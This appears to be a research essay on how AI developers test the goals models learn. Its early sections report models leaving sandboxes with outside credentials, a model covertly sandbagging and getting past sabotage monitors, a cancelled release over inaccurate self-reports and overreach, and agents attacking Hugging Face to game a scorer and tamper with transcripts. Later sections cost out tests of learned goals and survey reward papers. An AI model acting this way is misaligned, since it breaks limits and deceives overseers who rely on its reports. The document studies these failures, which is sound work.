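Outside testers may not check alignment either. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 through an API for ten business days before its release. It examined whether the model would speed up AI research but did not try to assess its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

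### A test in which two goals conflict

One of the tests of Mythos 5.2 comes close to a distinguishing case. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, and deliberately weakened it. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so a model that wanted above all to finish the task would leave, and a model that respected its limits would not. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

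| Model | Share of scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the last result, because Anthropic considers Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios, which could easily be chance, but the drop from Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be chance.

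Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 differs from Mythos 5.1 only in how often it suspects a test, and that neither model leaves the sandbox when it suspects one. Suspicion could then explain the whole drop from 21% to 3.1% only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in at least 85% of the scenarios. This is possible, since a model can suspect a test without writing that down, but it seems more likely that the model's behaviour also changed for other reasons.

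The test doesn't show what those reasons were. Mythos 5.2 may care more about its limits, or it may have learned that graders penalise this particular way of breaking them.

### Fewer flags, but less revealing reasoning

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. Like most results in the overview, this finding concerns behaviour.

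OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Transformer reports that OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it probably could not catch the model if it underperformed covertly.

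The number of flags is hard to interpret because it depends both on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor detects it. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 2% of tasks and the monitor catches 80% of these cases, so it flags 1.6% of tasks. If Astra misbehaved just as often but the monitor caught only 40% of cases, it would flag 0.8% of tasks, and Astra would look twice as safe as Sol.

Such a large fall in detection seems unlikely in ordinary coding work. The findings on evasion come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, and a monitor can read a model's actions as well as its reasoning. Still, to show that behaviour improved, OpenAI would need to know the detection rate for each model. It could estimate these rates by adding known cases of misbehaviour to both models' transcripts, each written in that model's usual style of reasoning, and counting how many the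 monitor finds.

Comparisons between releases also depend on the tests staying the same. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A reader who compared a later model's score on the new versions with Astra's original score could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

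### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond the scope of its task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the newspaper did not name the evaluations.

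In this case, a test after training clearly changed a release. The new model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", in which a model stops before it has finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. If OpenAI had measured only how often the model finished its work, the training might have looked like a success.

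The results would fit a model that had learned to finish the task even if that meant breaking the user's limits. But its inaccurate reports have at least two possible explanations. The model may have knowingly hidden what it did, or it may have been mistaken about it. News coverage calls the behaviour deceptive, which implies that the model knew. To confirm that, researchers would need evidence, of the kind the MASK benchmark collects, of what the model believed when it wrote the reports.

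Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. If that training includes tasks like those in the two evaluations, better scores on them will be weak evidence that the model has learned a better goal. Training Claude on blackmail scenarios made a blackmail test less informative for the same reason.

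In November, Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next generation of models to January 2027. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei described the delay as a precaution and said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. The delay is therefore not evidence about the goals of any particular model, unlike the GPT-6.1 decision.

### Inferring motives after an incident

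In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine why the agents behaved this way. The result is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

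The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, though its creators did not plan this. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They may have attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, or to learn how the automated scorer worked and fool it. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

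Good evidence supports this conclusion. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so stolen solutions would have been little use to them. They didn't submit the answers because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

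The agents therefore acted on what they believed the scorer rewarded, and the experiments with contrasting beliefs try to detect this behavior. But nobody ran copies of these agents that instead believed the scorer checked only the answer. METR could not do so afterwards because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

METR also found that at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was always to trick the automated scorer rather than people. This fits reward-seeking better than an attempt to hide a long-term goal from human overseers, although an agent with such a goal might not write it down.

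Some of the behaviour doesn't fit a simple desire for a high score. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. Recruiters sometimes argued that an agent had no chance of passing anyway, in which case it had little to lose. But METR also found a general inclination to help "peers", and agents joined the attack even though they realised it was out of scope and unethical. A researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this, but METR had no mandate to investigate it.

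#### How sure METR was

METR is more confident about what the agents did than about why they did it. It estimates that its data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or outputs the agents had falsified, but all the examples METR found were small and obvious tests.

The analysis itself is a bigger source of doubt. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR worries that this made the agents' reasoning look better than it was, and cannot rule out that Sol deliberately misled the investigators. Repeating the analysis with an unrelated model would help, especially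 on the question of motive, where the choice of excerpts matters a lot.

The investigation was also not fully independent. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. One of the noted redactions concerns how the research model was trained and used, which readers would need to know to connect the motive to a reward signal.

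Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases such as Claude working around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers the actions much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. It groups the unintended actions into four categories by what Claude did rather than why. A model that bypasses a restriction may value finishing the task more than complying, or it may not have understood that the restriction applied.

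### Tracing a finding to the reward

OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The comparison with Sol measures the combined effect of these changes and any other differences between the models. Suppose the only changes were new data, new tasks and a new grader. To find out what the new grader contributed, OpenAI would have to train another version of Astra with the old grader and everything else the same. This would measure the new grader's effect only in combination with the new data and tasks, and the effect might be different without them.

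Developers can do this kind of experiment, as Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI did when they changed 5% of a model's training data. They can also compare checkpoints from a single training run, which is less demanding. For example, if a model begins to exceed its scope halfway through reinforcement learning, developers can look at what it was being rewarded for at the time. However, training usually rewards many kinds of task at once, so this narrows down the possible causes without isolating one.

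After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement-learning runs. The Decoder reports that a full investigation, which would also cover the circumstances of an incident and the agents' reasoning, could take weeks or months.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers. It bases this on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, on the training these models went through, and on its alignment assessment. It claims only that the models' training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't fail together. If Claude models often recognised tests without mentioning it, both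 the record of earlier models and the current assessment would be less reassuring.

The cause of a change in behavior may be easier to trace with GPT-6.1 Astra than with most releases, because OpenAI plans to keep the same base model. If OpenAI repeated the later training and changed only the reward for staying in scope, GPT-6.1 would be the matched baseline. OpenAI could then give both models unfamiliar tasks that they can finish only by exceeding their authority, and vary whether the models expect the grader to reward finishing. If OpenAI changes several rewards at once, the same tests could still show whether the new model is safer, but not which reward made the difference.

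## What the added tests cost

Training a frontier model a second time just to compare two rewards is very expensive. For a university group working with an 8-billion-parameter model, the same comparison can cost a few hundred dollars in computing. At that scale, the time people spend writing and checking the tests is usually the larger expense.

### Training runs

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained five models with reinforcement learning: the matched baseline, the full trait model, one without health and science data, one with health data only, and the generic-helpfulness control. They also fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice. The trait model took no more computing to train than the baseline.

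A smaller paper could leave out two of the five models, the one trained without health data and the one trained only on health data. Those two tested whether good behaviour spreads from one subject to another, and a paper that doesn't claim this can still attribute a change to the new reward without them. It needs the other three models if the new reward comes with new conversations. If the old and new rewards use the same conversations, the baseline already serves as the control, and two models are enough.

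The savings are better used to repeat the remaining runs with different random seeds, which set things like the order of the training data. The error bars in the OpenAI study cover variation between test samples, so they don't show how much a result would change if somebody trained the same model again.

Three seeds per objective are too few for a permutation test, which checks how often shuffling the labels "old" and "new" would produce a gap as large as the real one. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.10. The minimum is 0.03 with four seeds per objective and 0.008 with five.

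Liu and colleagues needed far more runs because they wanted to know how each value affects the others. They trained 49 copies of each of four base models with DPO and 66 copies of each with supervised fine-tuning, 460 in total. They trained another 64 on sets of six values, and 4 to prepare the base models for DPO.

Using one base model, with 115 single-value runs, would have given similar results. When the researchers used the same training method on two base models, the matrices had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.94. However, they could not have known this without training more than one. Dropping one of the two training methods would have lost more information, since the methods gave noticeably different matrices. Of the 64 runs on sets of values, about 40 would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.43. A group that introduces a single objective needs none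 of these runs.

#### Why the number of runs is a poor measure of cost

A rough formula for the computing time of a DPO run is

$$\text{GPU-hours} \approx \frac{8ND}{3600 \times 2 \times 10^{14}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, and DPO needs another $2ND$ to run the reference model. The denominator is based on one graphics processor (GPU) sustaining $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a cautious figure for a modern data-centre chip.

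If each prompt and answer total 1,000 tokens, a DPO run by Liu and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 0.7 GPU-hours. All 528 runs together take roughly 500 GPU-hours, which costs $1,500 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

Preparing the data probably took more computing than the training did. The researchers had a 27-billion-parameter model judge 334,610 preference pairs against each of the 66 values, which is about 22 million judgements. At 1,000 tokens each, they would take about 1,700 GPU-hours.

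### Audits by people and by agents

Marks and colleagues recorded how long each human team worked before it discovered the documents about reward-model errors:

| Team's access | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| Weights and training data | 6 | 10 |
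| Chat access through an API only | Over 14, without success | Over 70 |

At an assumed $50 per hour, the second team's work cost $1,550 and the third's $500, while the fourth team spent more than $3,500 without finding the answer. These figures leave out the work of building the model and any autoencoders the teams trained before the game.

A blind audit also loses each auditor who learns the solution. One researcher in New York found the documents before most of the team in California had woken up, and the organisers had to separate everyone who had seen the solution from the rest.

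The published figure for automated audits is 25,000 tokens per run. At that rate, the 16 AuditBench runs on one target with one set of tools use 400,000 tokens, which would cost $2 at an assumed $5 per million tokens written.

Most of the cost comes from the agent rereading the conversation each time it acts. If it acts 50 times per run and rereads an average of 30,000 tokens each time, it reads 1.5 million tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens read, this rereading accounts for $1.50 of the roughly $1.63 that each run costs. Sixteen runs cost $26, or $130 with an agent priced five times as high. The whole benchmark, with 56 models and 13 sets of tools, takes 11,648 runs and costs about $19,000, plus the cost of running the target models.

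That estimate doesn't include developing the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found it impractical to run the full agent for every design decision, so they tuned their tools on 12 of the models with cheaper tests. The tools based on sparse autoencoders and similar methods needed several stages of filtering before an agent could use them. Other groups can skip much of this work because the researchers released the models, training data, agent and testing framework.

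### Looking inside the model

A group can sometimes download a sparse autoencoder instead of training one. AuditBench used one that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had released for Llama 3.3 70B, and Goodfire released another for Llama 3.1 8B. The group would still have to check that the autoencoder works on a fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning changes the model's activations.

Training a new autoencoder for an 8-billion-parameter model is not very expensive either. One with 65,536 features, trained on a billion tokens of text, would take around 16 GPU-hours, or $50. Having a language model label every feature would cost more, about $150 if it reads 2,000 tokens per feature.

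Persona vectors need no autoencoder. Liu and colleagues used at most 1,000 supporting and 1,000 opposing answers per value, which the model wrote itself. Weight steering needs two extra fine-tunes per value, yet it predicted side effects less well than persona vectors did. The choice of layer made little difference when comparing values, so a small team could test a few layers instead of all.

### A budget for a university group

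Suppose a group has a new preference objective that should make an 8-billion-parameter assistant more honest. It trains on 60,000 existing preference pairs with both the new objective and standard DPO, so the DPO model is the matched baseline. The budget makes these assumptions:

- Each answer and its prompt come to 1,000 tokens, and the model sees each pair once. One run then takes about 11 GPU-hours with either objective.
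- The group tries six settings for each objective, then trains five seeds with the best one.
- It writes 600 distinguishing cases, at three minutes each, and spends another 10 hours checking a language-model judge against human ratings. Before each case, it asks the model ten short questions to check that it knows the relevant fact.
- The judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 100 for each answer to a distinguishing case.
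- An agent like the one in AuditBench audits one model per objective, with 16 runs each.
- For the representation check, the group removes an honesty direction from all ten final models and repeats the 600 cases. It does the same with nine unrelated directions as controls.
- A GPU-hour costs $3, a million tokens cost $1 to read and $5 to write, and an hour of a researcher's time costs $50.

The prices are round-number assumptions rather than quotations, and so are the working hours.

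| Item | GPU-hours | API fees | Working hours | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning both objectives, 12 runs | 128 | $0 | 10 | $884 |
| Final models, 10 runs | 107 | $0 | 5 | $571 |
| Distinguishing cases | 5 | $40 | 40 | $2,055 |
| Automated audit | 10 | $50 | 20 | $1,080 |
| Representation check | 10 | $120 | 30 | $1,650 |
| Total | 260 | $210 | 105 | $6,240 |

People's time makes up 84% of the total cost. The group would probably pay for the tuning and for one run of each objective anyway. The rest adds about $540 in computing and API fees and a little over 90 hours of work. Even if failed runs doubled the computing time, that would add less to the cost than an extra week of someone's time.

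Using five seeds is a compromise between precision and cost. If the share of honest answers varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, five seeds give a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points for the gap between the two objectives. Three seeds would give about ±9, and ten would give about ±4. Going from five to ten would add about $320 in computing, so a group that expects a small effect should probably use ten.

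If the group has to cut something, it should cut the representation check first, because that check can't distinguish an honest assistant from one that represents honesty to please its grader. The baseline, the seeds and the distinguishing cases provide most of the evidence about which goal the model learned.

The budget also leaves out the control models needed to measure how often this audit detects a planted goal. Ten copies with a planted goal and ten harmless ones would add roughly $800 in computing and API fees, mostly for the audit agent, and perhaps 40 hours of work. Before training its own controls, the group could check that its agent works on the smaller versions of their models that Sheshadri and colleagues also released, which are based on Qwen 3 14B.

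These proportions change if the group uses reinforcement learning with long chains of thought. If the model writes four answers of 10,000 tokens to each of 60,000 prompts, and a reward model of the same size scores them, one run takes about 400 GPU-hours and the eight extra seeds cost nearly $10,000. The training runs together then cost more than everything else in the budget.

### Access, expertise and secrecy

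Open models give researchers free access to weights, but a useful audit may depend more on having the training data. The third human team in the auditing game had the weights but in practice only prompted the model. It succeeded by searching the training data for what those prompts revealed. A university group has its own fine-tuning data, but may not have the data used to train the model it started from.

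An open model may also lack a suitable starting point. Liu and colleagues wanted models that could follow instructions but had not yet been trained on any of the values in the study, so they made their own after filtering about 50,000 examples down to 19,748. Open models can save fees elsewhere, though. The researchers found that their 27-billion-parameter judge wrote more difficult conflicts than the commercial models that an earlier version of the test had used to write scenarios.

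The cost of expertise is harder to estimate. In the same study, the model that played the user called another model to write any document the user was sharing, such as a student's essay. The second model sometimes refused, and the refusal ended up in the user's message. The researchers found 1,240 corrupted prompts, repaired 952 and dropped the rest. Somebody had to read the conversations and recognise that the "user" was talking like an AI model, because error bars would not have revealed the problem.

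The group also has to keep its distinguishing cases out of training. If it uses those cases to choose the best of six settings, it has partly trained on the test, so it needs a separate set for tuning. It should also keep some of the final cases private so that later models can't learn them from the published paper. At three minutes each, 200 private cases would cost another $500.

### Whether labour is getting cheaper

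AI agents could reduce the largest item in this budget. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data, aiming to improve several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the improvement carried over to a held-out benchmark, longer audit conversations and models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents ideas from human researchers at the start did not improve the results.

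The study is good evidence that developers need less expert time to devise a fix when a benchmark already measures the problem. Whether the fix is cheaper overall also depends on the agents' computing bill, since testing a proposed method means training a model. It is weaker evidence about the university group's labour budget, most of which goes into building and checking tests. Agents can draft distinguishing cases quickly, but someone still has to work out which rival goals fit the training data and whether each case separates them.

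Making fixes easier to develop could increase the total amount of testing. If agents produce ten promising training methods instead of one, each method needs its own audit and its own training runs with different seeds. Developers would also need tests that the agents have not seen, because the agents select methods by benchmark score.

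## How often reward papers test learned goals, and why many do not

Papers on reward design seem to rarely test what goal a model learned, even though a small group may be able to run such a test for a few thousand dollars. No published review appears to have counted how many papers do.

### What existing reviews count

The reviews closest to this question measure other things. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders score 16 alignment benchmarks on eight properties, such as whether the benchmark measures how well a model handles unclear requests. None of the 16 measured whether a model helps users check its answers. The eight properties don't include the learned goal, and the coders scored benchmarks rather than reward papers.

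*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) is closer in subject. Its table sorts alignment papers by where the feedback comes from, how training uses it and what kind of reward model it produces, but has no column for how researchers tested the trained model.

Other reviews suggest that papers often omit even easier checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections did not report how often annotators agreed. It would be a little surprising if many papers that omit such a basic statistic about their training data tested for rival goals.

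The claim that reward papers rarely test learned goals is a reasonable guess, not a measured rate. To measure the rate, someone would have to draw reward papers at random and have two people code each one by a fixed rule. The rule could require a trained model, a matched baseline and at least one test case that distinguishes between possible learned goals. If no sampled paper met the rule, the sample would need about 72 papers to put the 95% confidence interval for the true rate below 5%.

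### When "out-of-domain" describes the judge

A paper can report an out-of-domain result that has nothing to do with a trained model's goal. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for long answers that are hard to judge from memory. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before it picks the better of two answers. To make its training pairs, they had a language model answer each question twice, with and without a reference document, and counted the answer written with the document as better.

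The larger version of the reward model was right on 91% of new pairs made in the same way. Hu and colleagues then tested it on two existing benchmarks, under the heading "Out-of-domain Evaluation". It averaged 78.5%, while two reward models of the same size with more training data averaged 70.5% and 73.4%. A third model, trained on 420,000 examples, did about as well as Hu and colleagues' model, which was trained on 27,000.

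This is a real distribution shift for the reward model. The result supports the claim that the reward model can rank answers unlike those it trained on, but it is not evidence about the goal of a language model trained on those rankings, because the test did not include such a model.

Hu and colleagues also trained language models, using DPO on pairs that their reward model had helped select. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three knowledge benchmarks rose from 45.9% to 48.0%. The gain came from two of the benchmarks, while accuracy on the third went from 50.19% to 50.12%. Pairs selected with a competing reward model raised the average to 47.1%. Hu and colleagues also call these trained-model results out-of-domain.

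The preferred answers in the reward model's training pairs were better supported, but they probably also contained more specific details. A language model trained on the reward model's choices could learn to say what the evidence supports, or to sound well researched. Knowledge questions that the model can answer don't separate these goals, because both lead to the correct answer. A question about an obscure subject with little evidence could separate them, because a model with the first goal would say that there is little evidence, while a model with the second might invent dates and names.

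The study includes one check for unintended behaviour, in the training of the reward model. This model was rewarded for correct judgements and for appropriate searches. When the researchers gave the search reward even for wrong judgements, the model began to search excessively. They did not check what the language models trained with the reward model had learned from their own reward.

### Seven papers as an illustration

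Other recent papers do test trained models on unfamiliar prompts. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), which divides up the reward for an answer to make RLHF more stable, trains models with one reward model and scores them with a larger, separately trained one. The test prompts include AdvBench, a set of requests meant to get around a model's safeguards. Using a second reward model is a useful precaution against a model that exploits the first one's quirks, but both reward models are built on Gemma models and may share some of those quirks.

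*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) gives extra weight to the most harmful answers in training. It tests the resulting models on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge which of two answers is less harmful. Neither training nor model selection used HarmBench, so the test is held out. But a model that tries to prevent harm and a model that refuses anything suspicious would both do well on it. The researchers could tell them apart by adding harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

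*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a small reward model on sparse-autoencoder features and used it to filter preference pairs for DPO. The paper measured the DPO-trained model's safety by checking whether it gave the safer of two prepared answers a higher probability. This is close to measuring the DPO loss on new pairs, and it does not test what the model writes when it is not given answers.

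*Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to train a reward model that scores progress from images. It tests the models on three unfamiliar simulated robot tasks, including opening a door, but does not train a robot on the scores.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) distinguishes the ideal goal, such as a helpful and honest model, from the formalised goal that stands in for it, such as annotators' preferences. It deliberately limits its central comparison to how well different algorithms optimise the formalised goal.

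*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing for a wrong goal, but it too looks for one in the judge, here a reward model that writes out its reasons before choosing an answer. In the paper's example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but its stated reason is that the reply uses a bulleted list.

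Lai and colleagues compared two reward models whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. On one benchmark, 59% of the first reward model's correct choices came with a wrong reason, compared with 40% for the second. They then trained a language model with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model trained with the first reward model got much worse at general tasks, science, coding and following instructions, while the one trained with the second kept improving.

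This is only one pair of reward models, and they differ in more than their reasons. The measurement also relies on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote or compiled the reference reasons and then decided whether other models' reasons matched them. Still, the result is a good argument for asking why a judge prefers an answer. The same question applies to the language model, since we can't tell from its general benchmark scores whether it now tries to comfort people or to format its replies well.

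| Paper | What it changes or compares | Test on held-out or unfamiliar material | System tested | Does this test separate rival goals? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | Reward model with search tools | Comparisons from other benchmarks; knowledge questions | Reward model; language models | No |
| *S2T-RLHF* | How RLHF divides up the reward | Safety prompts, scored by a second reward model | Language model | No |
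| *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* | Weight on the most harmful answers | HarmBench, scored by GPT-4o-mini | Language model | No |
| Liu and colleagues (SparseRM) | Small reward model built on sparse features | Held-out truthfulness and safety questions | Reward model; language models | No |
| Roy and colleagues | Training objectives for image-based rewards | Three new robot tasks | Reward model | No |
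| *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* | Preference-optimisation algorithms | None in the central comparison, which measures success on the formalised goal | Language models | No |
| Lai and colleagues | Reward model trained to give sound reasons | General, science, coding and instruction-following tasks | Language models | No |

The table is an illustration and can't be used to estimate a rate, because the papers are a convenience sample of work from 2025 and 2026 that proposes or compares a training signal or objective. Each row also describes particular tests rather than everything in the paper. Even if the seven papers had been a random sample and none had tested for rival goals anywhere, the true share of papers with such a test could be as high as 41%.

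### Why the tests are missing

#### Established benchmarks

Researchers can test a new reward model on many existing benchmarks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists at least 17 for reward models that score whole text answers, and others for video and medicine. *Personalized RewardBench* notes that most existing benchmarks evaluate reward models in isolation.

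These benchmarks also seem to influence how people build reward models. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and its successor agreed less for other groups' reward models than for their own. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the original. Hu and colleagues found that the training data of two competing reward models overlapped substantially with RewardBench.

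Trained language models have standard tests as well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a shift from comparing chat answers to testing models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and safety. A paper that reports these tests looks complete to readers who expect them.

Researchers know that reward-model accuracy isn't enough. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) described a mismatch between the reward model, the trained model and the metrics used to evaluate them, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) repeats the warning that high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee good results after training. But the usual remedy is a benchmark that better predicts the trained model's performance. For example, *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models on six dimensions of preference, and recommends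 this partly because the results correlate strongly with the alignment performance of language models. Better predictions of performance are useful, but they don't show what goals the trained model learned.

This explanation has the best support of the five, but a list of benchmarks doesn't show what reviewers ask for. Some conferences publish their reviews, so somebody could check how often reviewers of reward papers ask what the trained model learned.

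#### Cost and access

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* calls it "prohibitively expensive" to run full RLHF training just to evaluate a reward model. That is a good reason for a paper like the one by Roy and colleagues to test only the reward model.

Cost doesn't explain the other six papers in the table, which had already trained language models. Liu and colleagues ran their SparseRM experiments on two A40 graphics processors. Once the trained model and a baseline exist, the main expense is the time spent writing distinguishing cases, as in the worked budget for a university group. So cost is a good explanation for missing training runs but a weaker one for missing distinguishing cases.

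#### No agreed measure

Researchers have no standard score for a system's learned goals, and some doubt that one is possible. Without one, papers are harder to compare, and reviewers can dismiss a new test more easily.

But people have measured other things without an agreed definition. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks relied on contested or unclear definitions of what they measured. A paired design also requires less agreement than a universal score, because it compares only a few named goals.

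#### Separate communities

People who design rewards may simply not read the work on goal misgeneralization. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes research on the risks of AI agents as divided across safety, alignment, privacy, explainability and governance communities, but does not measure how divided it is.

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Roy and colleagues cite the two 2022 papers that established goal misgeneralization experimentally. Two reference lists are too few to support a general claim, but it would be easy to automate the same check for hundreds of papers. The division is also incomplete, since in 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic paired new training signals with tests of the trained model.

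#### The risk of a null result

A paper that reports a better reward and then no change in the learned goal looks weaker than one that stops after the first result. Even when the new reward works, there is a considerable risk that the test will miss the change. With the five seeds and the variation assumed in the university group's budget, a standard t-test would detect a real gain of 5 percentage points in honest answers only about 40% of the time.

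It is hard to establish whether this keeps tests out of papers, because there is no public record of tests that researchers never ran or never published. OpenAI did publish its finding that the effect of alignment documents faded on agentic tasks, but that study was about generalization, so a disappointing result still answered its question. In a reward paper, the same result would undercut the main claim.

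### The case for leaving the tests out

Some reward papers have no reason to test a learned goal. Roy and colleagues compared the accuracy of reward models trained with different objectives on the same network and data. A simple objective did best on average, with 68.9% accuracy compared with 66.4% for the runner-up. They suggest that much of the apparent progress from complex objectives may come from differences in data and network design. An experiment with a trained robot would add new sources of variation without making that comparison clearer.

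Researchers can also use a reward model without training on it, as in best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N responses. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so there is no new goal to test.

When people train with a reward model, the result depends on much more than the reward model itself. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, even whether the model families matched made a difference, and the learned goal probably depends on such details too. Testing one small language model in a reward paper might therefore provide little evidence about the goals of the next ten models that other people train with the same reward. On this view, the learned goal is a property of a training run, so whoever does the final run should test it.

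Specialists may also be better at testing learned goals. The designers of a reward tend to think of the rival goals they have already tried to prevent, and they have an interest in a good result. An outside auditor is less likely to share their blind spots.

Finally, a weak test could be worse than none. If a test misses most wrong goals, passing it is little evidence that the system learned the right ones. Readers who treated a pass as conclusive would be more misled than if the paper had included no test.

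### What a short test or a plain limit would add

These arguments are convincing when a paper claims only to have built a better component. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* shows how to limit a claim this way by stating which part of the path from ideal goal to trained model it studies. The problem arises when a result about a component is presented as a claim about alignment, as happened with SARM's score on a reward-model benchmark.

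Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers match each claim about alignment to the level at which they collected the evidence. OpenReward could do this in a sentence or two, by saying that training on the selected pairs raised average accuracy on three knowledge benchmarks, and that nobody tested whether the models had learned to be accurate or to sound well researched. Adding this takes little effort, and it gives a specialist a specific question to start from.

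The argument that goals depend on the training run also supports such a limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that a prompt designed to help users check answers raised one model's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. If even a prompt affects models so differently, a later specialist study of a different model can't show what goals the original paper's model learned. Designers can therefore leave the testing to specialists only if they release the trained model, its baseline and the training data.

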